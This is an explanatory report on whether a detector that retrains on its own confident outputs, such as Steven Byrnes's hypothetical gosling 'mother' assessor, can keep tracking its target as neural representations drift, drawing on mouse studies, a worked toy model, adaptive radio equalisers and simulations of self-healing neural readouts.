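# Can a detector that retrains itself on its own confidence keep tracking the same thing?

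## The gosling's mother detector and the question it raises

Filial imprinting is a form of learning in which a newly hatched bird fixes on a conspicuous object and follows it from then on. Goslings, the best-known case, imprint during a critical period about 13 to 16 hours after hatching. In nature they almost always imprint on their mother, but if no mother is nearby they will imprint on another animal, or even on a boot or a box.

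To follow its mother, a gosling has to recognise her, so some part of its brain must act as a detector, a learned function that takes in the brain's internal activity and measures how strongly that activity indicates the mother. The goose is the detector's referent, and the activity pattern that encodes her in the gosling's brain is her representation. The gosling keeps learning after it has imprinted, and this may change the representation even if the goose stays the same. A detector tuned to the old pattern would then gradually stop recognising her. It might avoid this by retraining itself on its own confident judgements, but nothing outside the detector checks those judgements, so it could end up tuned to something that isn't a goose. Whether a detector that retrains itself this way keeps tracking the same thing is also a question for any learned detector that reads a system which is still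 learning, including an artificial network.

### How innate circuits could train a detector

The gosling comes from Steven Byrnes's essay *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2022), part of a series on how people might safely use an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that learns like a brain. Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. One, which includes the cortex, learns from scratch during the animal's life; Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* compares it to an artificial neural network that starts with random weights. The other, the Steering Subsystem, consists of the hypothalamus and brainstem, and the genome largely specifies its circuits. Byrnes's example of such a circuit is a group of hypothalamic neurons that responds to under-nourishment by causing hunger, rewarding the cortex for getting food, and reducing growth and fertility.

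Social instincts are harder to build than hunger, because they depend on things that only the learning part can recognise. The learning part builds a world-model, a predictive model of the animal's surroundings, by cataloguing patterns in its sensory input and then patterns in those patterns. None of these patterns is labelled. Which neurons fire when the gosling sees its mother depends on what that particular gosling has learned, so the genome cannot specify a connection to them in advance. A learning algorithm could find the right neurons only if it had a ground truth to learn from, meaning a signal about the mother's presence that does not come from the detector itself. Byrnes treats this as a version of the symbol grounding problem, because the innate circuits need some way to link the symbols in the world-model to what they stand for.

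The link he proposes is a component he calls a Thought Assessor, which takes activity from the world-model as input and sends its output to the Steering Subsystem along a line that the genome specifies in advance. Innate circuits train it. For the assessor he labels MOMMY, the training signal comes from the bird's optic tectum (in mammals, the superior colliculus), a simple image processor in the Steering Subsystem. When the tectum detects something roughly mother-like during the critical period, it sends the signal, and the assessor's connections change so that the world-model activity arriving at that moment yields a high MOMMY score. The tectum's test must be loose, since boots and boxes pass it. The assessor can still become fairly discriminating because it learns the specific look of the one object that was there. After the critical period the training signal stops permanently, and from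 then on the assessor fires in proportion to how well the current view matches the appearance it learned. Other innate circuits can use that output to reward the gosling for being near its mother and looking at her.

Byrnes finds all this plausible but says he has not read enough of the imprinting literature to know whether it is correct. As an engineering design, it at least shows where the ground truth comes from and when it stops being available.

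The essay's second Thought Assessor predicts when to cringe. Byrnes supposes that it has learned to fire on the world-model activity for "my stomach is getting punched". The activity for someone else getting punched is different but overlaps with it, so seeing another person's misfortune produces a weaker cringe signal. Byrnes sees this spillover as useful, since reactions to other people's feelings might be built from it. In a mother detector it would be a problem, because an assessor responds to resemblance between activity patterns, and a pattern can resemble the right one without having the right cause.

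### The 95% rule

A reader of the essay thought the imprinting story lacked a mechanism by which the MOMMY assessor could improve over time, or at least not get worse. The reader pointed out that the critical period is short and that much about the mother will not show up in it. The gosling might learn her calls and smell later, for instance, because they coincide with the sight of her. Loved ones also change, so a parent's "my kid" assessor starts out on baby-like features and has to pick up new ones as the child grows.

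The reader's last point was that the learning part of the brain keeps changing, perhaps more than the outside world does. If its representations change, the assessors have to keep up or gradually lose accuracy. The reader considered this especially important for a rapidly improving AGI. If such a system had assessors for something like kindness, grounded early in its training, those "prosocial assessors" would have to keep working despite what the reader called ontological drift, a change in the basic concepts the system uses to understand the world.

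Byrnes did not accept the human parallels because he had been speculating about geese, and for all he knew the two kinds of bonding had nothing in common. He granted that the reader might be right about changing representations. But he also thought there might be no problem, by analogy with catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning wipes out old learning, and which is notoriously worse in artificial networks than in brains. If representations do change a lot, he was "slightly skeptical" that anything could solve the problem directly, because the grown gosling has no independent ground truth.

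To illustrate, Byrnes imagined a rule that whenever the assessor is more than 95% confident that it is looking at MOMMY, it is updated to be 100% confident. This rule is self-confirming, because the detector's own output decides both when to retrain and what counts as the right answer. Byrnes wasn't sure whether the rule would keep the assessor pointing at the real mother as the representations drift, or whether the assessor would "gradually go off the rails and trigger off weird patterns in noise". He asked whether the reader had something like this in mind.

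Byrnes also suggested a way around the question. If the imprinting mechanism gradually stops working, perhaps it switches off at some point, and the adolescent goose falls back on another mechanism, such as a desire to be with extremely familiar geese. He added that he knew very little about goose behaviour and that all of this was "casual speculation". He gave no derivation or simulation for the rule, and he does not defend it as a theory of imprinting. The rule is interesting because it is about the simplest way a detector could keep itself up to date without outside help, and because the two outcomes he named are so different.

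### Drift in an unchanged task

The detector needs such a rule only if the representations it reads change over time. Neuroscientists call this representational drift when the activity pattern that encodes a thing gradually changes although the thing itself does not. The experiment that did most to establish drift in the cortex used mice in a virtual maze.

Driscoll, Pettit and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic reorganization of neuronal activity patterns in parietal cortex*, trained mice to run down a T-shaped corridor. White or black walls at the start indicated which way to turn at the end for a reward. Once the mice had mastered the task, the experimenters used a microscope to track the same neurons from day to day in the posterior parietal cortex, a region that links what an animal sees to what it does. The mice's performance stayed near-perfect for the weeks this lasted. Silencing activity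 in this region in a separate group cut performance from about 85% correct to just above chance, which showed that the mice relied on it.

On any one day, each neuron fired around a certain point in the maze, and together the neurons covered the whole run. Weeks later the population still covered the whole run, but with different neurons. After about 20 days, a neuron whose activity had been clearly related to the task was more likely to have lost or switched that relation than to have kept it. Only about 7% of neurons stayed consistent throughout. Small shifts in how the mice ran could have produced some of this change, so the experimenters modelled each neuron's activity from the animal's running, its position, the visual scene and the rewards. Differences in behaviour affected the activity, but only a little compared with the change over time.

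A fixed detector decays under these conditions for a reason that simple algebra makes plain. Take the simplest kind, which multiplies each neuron's activity by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ

Here z₁ to zₙ are the activities of n neurons and w₁ to wₙ are their weights. If drift changes the activities by d₁ to dₙ, the score changes by w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₙdₙ. Some changes cancel out in that sum. With hundreds of neurons, there are so many ways to cancel that a population can reorganise itself a good deal before the detector gets worse. But if the drift were unrelated to the weights, the changes would eventually stop cancelling. The neurons with the largest weights would become inactive or start responding to other things, and the score for the same object would fall.

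Both halves of this appear in the mouse data. Driscoll and colleagues fitted a decoder to one day's recordings and tried it on later days, and it did worse the longer the gap. It still told the two kinds of trial apart better than chance, because most of the changing neurons gained or lost a preference and fewer than 5% reversed one. Rule, Loback and colleagues (2020), in *Stable task information from an unstable neural population*, used the same recordings to test whether the drift was confined to harmless directions. The drift lay mostly in directions that mattered little, more so than random change would, but part of it did not, and they concluded that drift would eventually destroy any readout with fixed weights. They could keep a readout accurate by adjusting its weights by roughly 10% a day, but the adjustments used the mouse's true position in the maze as the correct answer, and Byrnes's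 gosling no longer gets that kind of information.

A further result from the maze is more worrying for a mother detector than plain decay. When two of the mice learned new wall patterns, the neurons that took on the new patterns came disproportionately from those that had been active for the familiar ones within the previous ten days. A detector that still gave those neurons heavy weights could lose some of its response to the old object and acquire some response to a new one. (The experimenters did not test a detector in this way; it is an inference from which neurons took part.)

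It is uncertain how much of this carries over to geese. *Statistics of cortical representational drift can enable robust readout* (Micou and O'Leary, 2026) describes drift as present in many brain areas, where it reconfigures population codes over days to weeks. But Driscoll and colleagues suspected that their result might be peculiar to association areas like the parietal cortex, and Rule and colleagues note that primary sensory and motor areas can be remarkably stable. If the MOMMY assessor draws on something close to raw vision, it is a serious possibility that there is no problem at all, as Byrnes suggests. That seems less likely for an assessor of kindness, which would have to draw on something much more abstract.

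### What can change, and what can become of the detector

Another commenter under Byrnes's essay objected that mother geese hardly change in appearance, so a chick may never need to update its assessor. That is a fair reply to the point about growing children, but it doesn't address drift, which occurred in the mice even though their maze looked the same.

The activity that reaches a detector depends on the state of the referent, the surroundings, and how the brain encodes them, and any of these can change by itself. When a child grows, the referent changes, and a good detector should follow. In drift proper, the encoding changes while the child and the room stay the same. The detector should follow this change too, though it carries no new information about the child. When the light fails, or the gosling looks at its mother from another angle, neither the mother nor the encoding changes.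 The old pattern will probably return, so a detector that had retrained itself heavily on the temporary one would have lost something it still needed. Even experimenters have trouble telling these changes apart. *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift* (2026) traces part of what looks like drift to changes in how an animal samples an image, which is a change in the input. A detector has a harder task than the experimenters because it receives only the activity, and all three kinds of change reach it in the same form.

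We can describe what happens to the detector under the 95% rule by following its template, the activity pattern to which it currently responds most strongly. Byrnes named two outcomes, and there are at least two more. In tracking, the template moves with the mother's representation, and the detector keeps firing for her and seldom for anything else. The detector can also fall silent if her representation gets so far from the template that nothing reaches 95%, after which the rule never applies again. It may also freeze on an old template, firing for the mother only in the occasional view that still produces something like the old pattern. In capture, the template settles on something other than the mother, such as a different goose or a recurring pattern in the noise. Capture begins with false triggers, which are firings that occur when she is absent, because the detector retrains on each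 confident one.

If the detector went silent, the gosling could at least notice from within that the detector had stopped firing. The gosling could not tell tracking from capture that way, because in both cases the detector fires often and with high confidence. Only someone who knows where the mother is can tell which has happened.

Byrnes's "Not sure" leaves room for four positions. The first, a hopeful one, is that a detector can follow a drifting code by itself, as long as the code moves only a little between retrainings. The second is that the rule trains the detector to respond to noise, because every false trigger it learns from makes the next one likelier. The third is a compromise in which several cues, such as the mother's look, call and smell, are checked against one another, so that no detector relies only on its own confidence. The fourth and most sceptical is that no internal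 check is enough, and that the detector needs a signal from outside or else should stop updating.

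## What the rule does, step by step and with numbers

Byrnes's one-sentence rule doesn't specify how the detector calculates its confidence or how much it changes when it retrains. The model below fills both gaps in about the simplest way possible. It is this report's own illustration, and its figures are calculated, not measured in geese.

The detector reads 100 neurons. Their activity at any moment is a list of 100 numbers, which we can picture as an arrow in 100-dimensional space. The mother's representation and the template are both arrows of length 4, and the angle between them measures the detector's error. At 0° the template matches her representation exactly, and at 90° they have nothing in common. Each neuron's activity also includes random noise with a standard deviation of 1. One input in ten contains the mother plus noise, and the rest contain only noise.

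For every input, the algorithm is:

1. Score the input by measuring how far it extends in the template's direction.
2. Convert the score into a confidence that the mother is present.
3. If the confidence exceeds 95%, move the template a fraction η (the Greek letter eta) of the way towards the input, then rescale it to length 4. Otherwise leave the template alone.

Without the retraining, this is a standard kind of detector, which seismologists use to find repeated events in a continuous recording. It compares a template with successive stretches of the data and reports a detection when the match exceeds a threshold, as Ringdal, Harris and colleagues describe in *Adaptive Waveform Correlation Detectors for Arrays*.

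The conversion in step 2 is an application of Bayes' rule. If the template is right, scores cluster around 4 when the mother is present and around 0 when she is absent, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. Absence is nine times as common as presence. For a score s this gives

confidence = 1 / (1 + 9e^(8 − 4s))

A score of 2, halfway between the two clusters, gives a confidence of only 10% because the mother is usually absent. A score of 4 gives 99.7%. Confidence reaches 95% at a score of about 3.29.

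### Silence comes before error

If the mother's representation drifts while the template stays fixed, her average score falls from 4 to 4 cos θ, where θ is the angle between them. The noise scores don't change, because noise has no preferred direction. The table shows the results at a fixed threshold of 3.29.

| Angle between template and referent | Share of appearances detected | Share of firings that are correct | Average number of inputs per firing |
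|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 76% | 99.4% | 13 |
| 30° | 57% | 99.2% | 17 |
| 45° | 32% | 98.6% | 30 |
| 60° | 10% | 96% | 96 |
| 75.5° | 1.1% | 71% | about 630 |
| 90° | 0.05% | 10% | about 2,000 |

The detector misses most of the mother's appearances long before its firings become unreliable. At 60° it misses nine appearances out of ten, yet 96% of its firings are still correct, and that share drops below 95% only at about 61°. Noise alone reaches the threshold about once in 2,000 inputs, so correct firings outnumber false ones even when the response to the mother is badly weakened. At 90° the mother no longer affects the score, and the 10% of firings that are still correct coincide with her presence by chance.

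The confidence doesn't reflect any of this, because the formula assumes that the template still matches the mother. A score of 3.5 produces a confidence of 98% whatever the true angle. Given that score, the real probability that she is present is about 69% at 75.5° and 10% at 90°. Every firing has a confidence above 95% because the rule requires it. The falling rate of firing would be a better warning, unless the detector lowers its threshold to keep that rate constant.

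### How fast the template can follow

So far we have treated the template as fixed, but the rule moves it. To check whether it moves fast enough to keep up with the mother's representation, we assume that the representation turns steadily in one direction and ignore the noise in the updates for now.

When the detector fires for the mother at an angle θ, her arrow extends 4 sin θ to the side of the template. The template covers a fraction η of that distance. Since the template has length 4, it turns through an angle of η sin θ, measured in radians (one radian is about 57°). But she is present in only a tenth of the inputs, and the detector catches only some of those appearances. If D(θ) is the share it catches, the average correction per input is

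correction = 0.1 × η × D(θ) × sin θ

As a template falls further behind, each detection corrects it more because sin θ grows, but it gets fewer detections because D(θ) falls. The product D(θ) sin θ is 0.19 at 15°, peaks at 0.29 near 33°, and falls to 0.09 at 60°. Multiplying the peak by 0.1η gives the fastest drift that the template can follow, which is about 0.16° per input for η = 0.1 and 0.016° per input for η = 0.01. With η = 0.01, the template can keep up only if the representation takes at least 5,500 inputs, about 550 of them with the mother in view, to turn through a right angle.

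If the drift is slower than this, the template settles at a fixed angle behind the mother's representation, where the correction balances the drift. For η = 0.01 and a drift of 0.01° per input, that angle is about 14°. The detector still catches 72% of the mother's appearances, compared with 76% for a perfect template. So in this simple case, Byrnes's hopeful outcome happens. The rule contains no information about the mother beyond what the template started with, but it can follow her representation through any total amount of change, provided the change is slow enough.

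### The price of a large step

A larger η moves the template faster but also makes it pick up more noise. Each time the detector fires for the mother, the input also contains random activity in the 99 directions at right angles to the template, and the template moves towards that activity too.

In any one of these directions, an update adds a random error of about η/4 radians. It also removes a fraction η of the error that earlier updates left behind. The variance v of the accumulated error therefore settles where

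v = (1 − η)²v + (η/4)²

which for small η gives v ≈ η/32. Adding up 99 directions and taking the square root, we get a typical error of √(99η/32) radians. This is about 32° for η = 0.1 and 10° for η = 0.01, and it is there even if the mother's representation isn't drifting at all. Engineers call this kind of random wandering jitter.

With η = 0.1, jitter alone keeps the template at roughly the angle where the correction is strongest, so the correction can barely get stronger to counter drift. Jitter therefore lowers the fastest drift the template can follow on average from 0.16° to roughly 0.12° per input. With η = 0.01, the limit hardly changes.

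The best step η therefore depends on the drift, and no step eliminates both lag and jitter. With the same drift of 0.01° per input, a step of 0.1 reduces the lag to just over 1° but causes 32° of jitter. A step of 0.01 leaves a lag of 14° and jitter of 10°, which combine to about 17° because they are at right angles to each other. The best step is near 0.015, where the total error is about 15°.

The top speed also depends on the number of neurons. If the detector read 1,000 neurons instead of 100, and the mother's representation still had length 4, η would have to be ten times smaller to keep the jitter the same, and the top speed would also fall tenfold. For the same jitter, each neuron that adds noise but no information about the mother therefore lowers the top speed.

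The same trade-off applies to any device that follows a moving signal through noise. ESA notes that a satellite navigation receiver reduces noise by averaging the signal over a longer time, but copes better with rapid motion if it averages over a shorter time.

### Why the detector loses its hold suddenly

An increase in drift speed of little more than a tenth can take the detector from working reasonably well to failing completely. With η = 0.01 and a drift of 0.015° per input, the template lags by 24° and the detector still catches 64% of the mother's appearances. At 0.017°, the correction can't balance the drift at any angle, so the lag keeps growing. Once it passes 33°, every further degree makes detections rarer and the correction weaker, so the lag grows faster.

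An oscillator locking to an external drive has a similar threshold. In the Adler equation, which *Nonlinear dynamics of a solid-state laser with injection* describes as the simplest model of this locking, the phase difference Φ between the oscillator and the drive changes at a rate of Δ − k sin Φ, where Δ is the mismatch in their frequencies and k is the strength of the coupling. The phase difference settles at a constant value if Δ is no greater than k, and otherwise drifts indefinitely. The template obeys an equation of the same form, with the speed of drift in place of Δ and 0.1ηD(θ) in place of k. But k is constant, while D(θ) shrinks as the angle grows, so the template loses its lock much sooner. An oscillator that slips also returns to the right phase on the next cycle, whereas a template in 100 dimensions is not confined to a circle that would bring it back.

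Even if the drift is slow, the detector can lose track of the mother if she is away for long enough. At a drift of 0.01° per input and η = 0.01, the correction is larger than the drift for angles between 14° and about 51°, so a template displaced to anywhere in that range will recover, but one displaced beyond 51° will not. If the mother disappears while her representation keeps turning, the lag grows from 14° to 51° in about 3,700 inputs. When she comes back, the detector fires for her too rarely to catch up, although it could have followed the same drift indefinitely if she had stayed.

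So at some speeds the detector can keep its lock but could not regain it after losing it. Engineers make the same distinction for phase-locked loops, circuits that keep an oscillator in step with an incoming signal. *Hold-in, pull-in, and lock-in ranges of PLL circuits* (2015) distinguishes the range of frequency mismatches over which a loop can hold an existing lock from the narrower range within it over which the loop can acquire a lock from any starting state.

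Once the template no longer matches the mother, it changes very little if nothing else in the gosling's world resembles the template. The detector fires about once in 2,000 inputs, mostly for noise, and each false trigger turns the template towards that noise. The turn is in a random direction, by about 1.4° with η = 0.01 and about 14° with η = 0.1. Two random directions in 100 dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so the template is unlikely to match the mother again by chance. This is a mild version of the outcome that Byrnes feared, because the detector does respond to patterns in noise, but very rarely.

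### Capture by another goose

A detector can keep firing for the wrong thing only if the wrong thing keeps appearing. Suppose there is a second goose whose representation also has length 4 and lies at 60° to the mother's. The two geese never appear together. The template starts exactly on the mother's representation, and neither representation drifts.

According to the table, the detector fires on 10% of the second goose's appearances. If she appears in 30% of inputs, three times as often as the mother, these false triggers make up 28% of all firings at the start. The confidence formula doesn't account for them because it treats everything other than the mother as noise.

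The template drifts away from the mother even though she causes 72% of the firings at first. Detecting her turns the template only if it already points away from her, and at the start it doesn't. Every false trigger from the second goose turns the template towards that goose, which then sets off the detector more often. For η = 0.01, the template has turned by 50° after roughly 2,000 inputs, and it settles about 57° from the mother and 3° from the second goose. The detector then fires on 76% of the second goose's appearances and 13% of the mother's, so it fires more often than before, but only about 5% of its firings are correct.

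The result depends on how closely the two geese resemble each other and how often each appears:

- If they are 60° apart and appear equally often, the template settles halfway between them. The detector catches 57% of each one's appearances, so half of its firings are wrong.
- If they are 70° apart and appear equally often, the template stays within about 3° of the mother. There is a second resting place equally close to the other goose, with the dividing line at 35°. If the template lags by more than that in the wrong direction, it will end up on the other goose.
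- If they are 70° apart and the second goose appears three times as often, she captures the template from the start.

A stricter threshold helps little here. Raising the required confidence to 99% moves the threshold to a score of about 3.70. The second goose then sets off the detector less often, which slows the capture, but in the first example, where the two geese are 60° apart and the second appears three times as often as the mother, the template still ends up beside the second goose. The stricter threshold also excludes many genuine appearances of the mother, so the fastest drift that the template can follow falls by nearly 30%.

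At least in the model, capture is a more serious threat than noise, because it can happen whenever a lookalike is around often enough, even without drift or an unlucky run of errors. Goslings in a flock presumably see plenty of other geese. We would need to measure how alike these geese look to a gosling to know whether 60° is pessimistic or generous.

### Receivers that learn from their own decisions

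Communications engineers have long worked with devices that retrain on their own output. A telephone line or radio channel distorts a signal, so each transmitted symbol spills into its neighbours. An equaliser is a filter in the receiver that undoes the distortion. Its adjustable weights, or coefficients, correspond to the detector's template.

*Techniques for Adaptive Equalization of Digital Communication Systems* (1966) describes an early automatic equaliser that set its weights using test pulses before transmission began and then kept them fixed. It needed another training period whenever the channel changed. The paper therefore proposes an equaliser that adjusts itself using the transmitted data.

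In the method that became standard, called decision-directed adaptation, the receiver compares the equaliser's output with the symbols that can occur, for example the levels −3, −1, 1 and 3, and picks one. It then adjusts the weights as if that choice were correct. Qureshi writes in *Adaptive Equalization* (1985) that this works because the decisions are right with high probability in normal operation, and that it can follow slow changes in the channel. Qureshi's analysis closely matches the toy model: a larger step tracks faster, but the extra mean-square error grows in proportion to the step size, the number of coefficients and the noise power. The technique is still in use, and *Learning to deform the matched filter* (2026) uses a decision-directed equaliser with 51 coefficients and a step size of 0.01 as its main conventional benchmark.

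Starting up is harder than keeping going. If the weights are far off at first, many decisions are wrong, and the weights may then never reach their correct settings, according to *Analysis of Decision-Directed Equalizer Convergence* (1980). Macchi and Eweda (1984), in *Convergence analysis of self-adaptive equalizers*, showed that the algorithm converges to a perfect equaliser if one exists, the channel is free of noise, and the "eye" is open at the start, meaning that the possible symbols are already far enough apart for the receiver to distinguish them. If the eye is not open, the algorithm may settle at other points, some of them with a poor error rate. Noise shifts the final settings away from those that training on known symbols would give, and stronger noise shifts them further.

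The toy model leaves out another kind of failure seen in receivers, because its detector always assumes that the mother is present 10% of the time. *Analysis of a decision-directed receiver with unknown priors* (Davisson and Schwartz, 1970) studies a receiver that estimates how often each of two signals occurs by counting its own decisions. A run of errors distorts the estimate, which causes more errors, and the estimated frequency of one signal may eventually reach zero. The paper calls this a runaway. It is certain below a critical signal-to-noise ratio, but quite improbable even at moderate ratios. A mother detector that estimated her frequency from its own firings could fail in the same way. As it fired less often, its estimate of her frequency would fall, and it would require a higher score before firing.

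Two results weaken the rule that most decisions must be right at the start. In *On the Decision-Directed Equalization of Constant Modulus Signals*, Papadias and Slock argue that the rule does not seem to hold for signals whose symbols differ only in phase. Picchi and Prati (1987) added a flag, similar to Byrnes's threshold, that stops adaptation when the equaliser's current error is not reliable enough to learn from. They showed that with this change a standard decision-directed algorithm can converge from a closed eye, without a known training sequence. Padan (1982), in *Adaptive digital matched filters*, found that a suitable threshold can also speed up learning in a receiver that teaches itself, though such a receiver is practical only in special cases.

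The success of these receivers does not guarantee that the gosling's detector will work. A receiver is designed for a known set of symbols, and one of them is always present during a transmission. The mother detector faces long stretches without the mother, and other geese that no one has listed in advance. Even with their advantages, equalisers can stay locked onto incorrect settings for long periods, as Kennedy, Pulford and colleagues note in *When Has a Decision-Directed Equalizer Converged?* They propose a test that uses only the equaliser's output. If the transmitted symbols are independent of one another, an output with correlations between successive symbols must be wrong, and for two-valued symbols an output without such correlations must be the original sequence, apart from a possible delay. The test relies on the engineers knowing a statistical property of the transmitted symbols,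 and a gosling would need to know something comparable about when its mother comes and goes.

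## The case that a detector can follow a drifting code by itself

The maze mice kept choosing the correct turn while their parietal code drifted, so whatever part of the brain reads that code presumably kept up with it. The mice were rewarded for each correct run, which their brains may have used as an outside signal. The optimistic view is that a detector doesn't need one. If the code changes a little at a time, the detector is still mostly right after each change, so it can treat its own output as the correct answer while it relearns the small part that has gone wrong.

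This only makes sense if drift moves information around without destroying it. *Learning continually with representational drift* (2025), a review, defines drift this way and counts changes in activity that come with changes in performance as learning or forgetting. By this definition, a drifting code still contains information about the mother, but it is uncertain whether the detector can find it.

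### How much relearning real drift demands

Rule and colleagues estimated from the mouse recordings that a detector would have to relearn only a modest amount each day. If it had to relearn everything, it would have little hope of keeping up. They fitted a separate decoder for each day but penalised differences between one day's weights and the next. Once they let the weights change by about 12–25% per session, these decoders could match ones fitted to each day without the penalty.

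Those decoders read only 100 to 200 neurons, at most a tenth of the number that typically feed a large cortical neuron. A decoder with more inputs needs to change less to keep up with the drift. When the researchers pooled 1,238 cells from several mice, the change needed levelled off at less than 4% a day. But a detector can't avoid this change by reading only the most dependable neurons, because no more than 1% of cells stayed among the most informative tenth throughout.

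The figures are this low partly because real drift has structure. Rule and colleagues also simulated random drift that degraded a decoder as fast as the real drift did. On the simulated drift, a decoder that corrected its own errors had to change its weights by 93% a day to do as well as on the recordings. With changes of 10% a day, it did worse than chance.

The study is evidence that the necessary correction is small, but it doesn't show that a detector could find that correction by itself. The researchers fitted the day-by-day decoders to the mouse's actual movements, and their 10%-a-day rule, known as least mean squares, also learned by comparing its predictions with those movements.

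### A readout that teaches itself

In *Self-healing codes*, two of the same researchers, Rule and O'Leary (2022), simulated 100 neurons that encode an animal's position on a track. Each neuron fires around a preferred position that changes over time, but the population always covers the whole track. This population sends input to downstream readout neurons, each of which has learned at the start to fire at one position. After that, unlike in the earlier study, the readout neurons get no information about where the animal really is.

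The readout relearns through Hebbian learning, in which a connection strengthens when the neurons at both its ends are active together. (The 95% rule is roughly Hebbian too, since moving the template towards the input increases the weights of whichever neurons are active when the detector fires.) Rule and O’Leary combine this with homeostasis, the automatic adjustment that keeps a neuron's activity at its usual level. Take an input neuron with activity x, a readout neuron with activity y, and a connection of weight w between them. At each update, w changes in proportion to

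δ × (average of xy − w) − ρw

The average is over all positions on the track, and ρ is a small constant that makes unused weights decay. The important term, δ, measures how far the readout neuron's variability has fallen below its original level. A healthy readout neuron fires strongly at its own position and little elsewhere, so its activity varies a lot as the animal moves. When drift weakens its input, the peak shrinks, δ becomes positive, and learning switches on. Once the variability returns to its original level, δ is zero and only the slow decay continues.

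Suppose twenty input neurons drive a readout neuron at its preferred position, and one of them starts firing somewhere else. The other nineteen still make the readout neuron fire in the right place. If another input neuron starts firing there, it is active at the same time as the readout neuron, so its connection strengthens. The neuron that stopped firing there is now active mostly when the readout neuron is quiet, so its connection weakens. By the time all twenty fire elsewhere, others have replaced them, and the readout neuron still fires at the same position.

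Rule and O'Leary tested this by giving the encoding neurons new random preferences, one neuron at a time. They made 200 changes, enough to replace the whole code twice. With fixed weights, the readout neuron's firing weakened but its preferred position didn't move. The detector in the toy model also weakened before it became inaccurate.

Homeostasis without relearning gave a worse result in the long run. It compensated for small amounts of drift by raising the readout neuron's sensitivity. But after a substantial share of the inputs had changed, some other position happened to drive the neuron more strongly, and the neuron began responding to that position at its normal firing rate instead of going silent. With Hebbian learning added, the neuron kept responding to its original position through both replacements of the code.

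### Why a steady firing rate helps

Homeostasis can help even though a more sensitive detector makes more mistakes. In the toy model, when the template is 60° from the mother's representation, homeostasis has to lower the threshold from 3.29 to about 1.93 to restore the original firing rate. The detector then catches 53% of her appearances instead of 10%. Noise also sets it off much more often, so only 69% of its firings are correct, compared with 96% at the old threshold.

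The template nevertheless recovers much faster. Each firing for the mother turns it towards her by the same amount as before, but there are now about five times as many, so the corrective pull is about five times stronger. The extra false triggers from noise only add jitter.

We can repeat the calculation at every angle, assuming that the threshold adjusts instantly and again ignoring noise in the updates. The correction peaks near 50° instead of 33°. With η = 0.01, the fastest drift that the template can follow rises from 0.016° to 0.028° per input. Homeostasis hardly changes anything when the template is already tracking well, but it makes a bigger difference when the detector has fallen far behind. At a drift of 0.01° per input, the detector with a fixed threshold could not recover from a lag of more than 51°, whereas the one with homeostasis can recover from lags of up to just over 80°.

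But with homeostasis, we can no longer use a falling firing rate to detect that the template is off target. Homeostasis could also amplify the scores instead of lowering the threshold, with the same effect on firing. At 60°, it would multiply every score by about 1.7. The detector would then still report at least 95% confidence whenever it fired, although 31% of its firings would be false. The extra pull also isn't specific to the mother. If a second goose's representation is also 60° from the template, the lower threshold makes the detector fire about five times as often for her too.

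### Competition and an internal model

The self-teaching readout neuron kept its position through two replacements of the code, but the learning rule has a bias that builds up over time. The mathematics is easiest to see in the linear version that Rule and O’Leary derive. There, each update amounts to a regression: the readout looks for weights that reproduce its own output from the current inputs, with some allowance for drift. If a pattern of activity across the encoding neurons has variance λ, and the allowance is a, the update multiplies the readout's sensitivity to that pattern by

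λ / (λ + a)

Patterns that vary little are mostly noise, and the update is right to suppress them. But it also suppresses the quieter parts of the signal. With a = 1, a pattern of variance 10 keeps 91% of its weight in an update and a pattern of variance 5 keeps 83%. Homeostasis then scales everything back up. After 30 such updates in a code that isn't drifting, the louder pattern has gained on the quieter one by a factor of nearly 14, even though both may carry information about the animal's position. (The variances are only an illustration, but any difference in variance has this effect.)

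Rule and O'Leary simulated 60 neurons reading out position on a circular track through ten complete replacements of the code. With only Hebbian learning and homeostasis, the readout collapsed onto a few favoured positions.

The researchers kept the readout spread over the whole track by making its neurons compete. They divided each neuron's activity by the population's average, so that neurons responding to the same position reduced one another's activity. But nothing tied an individual neuron to its own position, and noise eventually made neurons swap positions. If a gosling's detector for its mother swapped in this way with its detector for another goose, the gosling would still have a good detector for each bird but would follow the wrong bird.

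In the most durable versions, the readout neurons also had fixed connections to each other. These connections store which readout neurons were active together at the start, when all of them were still accurate. For example, only neurons for nearby positions tend to fire together. One version uses this record to predict the readout's activity and feeds back the difference between the prediction and what the inputs indicate. The feedback is strong for patterns that used to encode position and weak for all others. The readout therefore responds mainly to changes that look like movement along the track, and it retrains on this filtered activity. A simpler version, which predicts each neuron's activity from the activity of the whole readout in one step, also worked.

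Even an internal model can't detect every error. On the circular track, the whole readout could slowly rotate, because a rotated map has the same internal relations as the original. A T-shaped maze has no such symmetry, and the readout didn't slide around it.

### How long each version lasts

Rule and O'Leary matched their simulated drift to recordings from three of the mice in the original maze experiment to estimate how many days each readout would last. A readout with fixed weights stayed approximately stable for about 10 days. Hebbian learning with homeostasis extended this to a few months, and a stable internal model extended it to over a year.

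These lifetimes come from simulations. The recordings covered between 35 and 58 days, so the longer figures depend on drift continuing in the same way. They also depend on the readout retraining once a day, and on 100 idealised neurons being a fair stand-in for the 10,000 or more connections that a real cortical neuron receives. Rule and O'Leary call the calibration a best effort and say that a rigorous test would need new experiments. The criterion for "stable" also varies. In a separate set of survival tests, where an error of 0 is a perfect match with the original and 1 is chance, they counted a readout as surviving until its error exceeded 0.75, which would be a very lenient standard for a mother detector.

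How the code drifted made little difference in these simulations. Readouts lasted about as long whether the encoding neurons changed one at a time, all changed gradually, or each kept changing in a consistent direction for a while. The amount of drift between updates mattered much more. With Hebbian learning and homeostasis, the readout degraded faster in proportion to that amount. With predictive feedback, the readout failed abruptly, as the toy detector did. It remained stable at moderate amounts of drift, then lost stability when updates were about 25 time steps apart, in a simulation where 100 steps roughly replace the code.

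The readout's weights can also drift. Rule and O'Leary normally let 1% of the variance in these weights change at random each day. Higher rates destabilised the readouts without an internal model, while readouts with one could tolerate about 8%.

The improvement from 10 days to a few months is the most relevant result for Byrnes's question, because each readout neuron in that case uses only its own output and its usual activity level. The result supports the claim that a detector can outlast the code it started with, but not that it can do so indefinitely. The toy model's results were more favorable on this point, but its detector had a single unchanging target and no competing signals in the drift calculations.

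The result of over a year also requires connections that were correct at the start and don't drift. Rule and O'Leary point out that some brain circuits are stable enough to make this plausible, though they leave open how a brain would learn or update such a model. The stored connections contain no information about where the animal is now, so the system still has no outside signal. But it isn't a detector relying on its own confidence, and a lone MOMMY assessor would have no neighbours to compare itself with.

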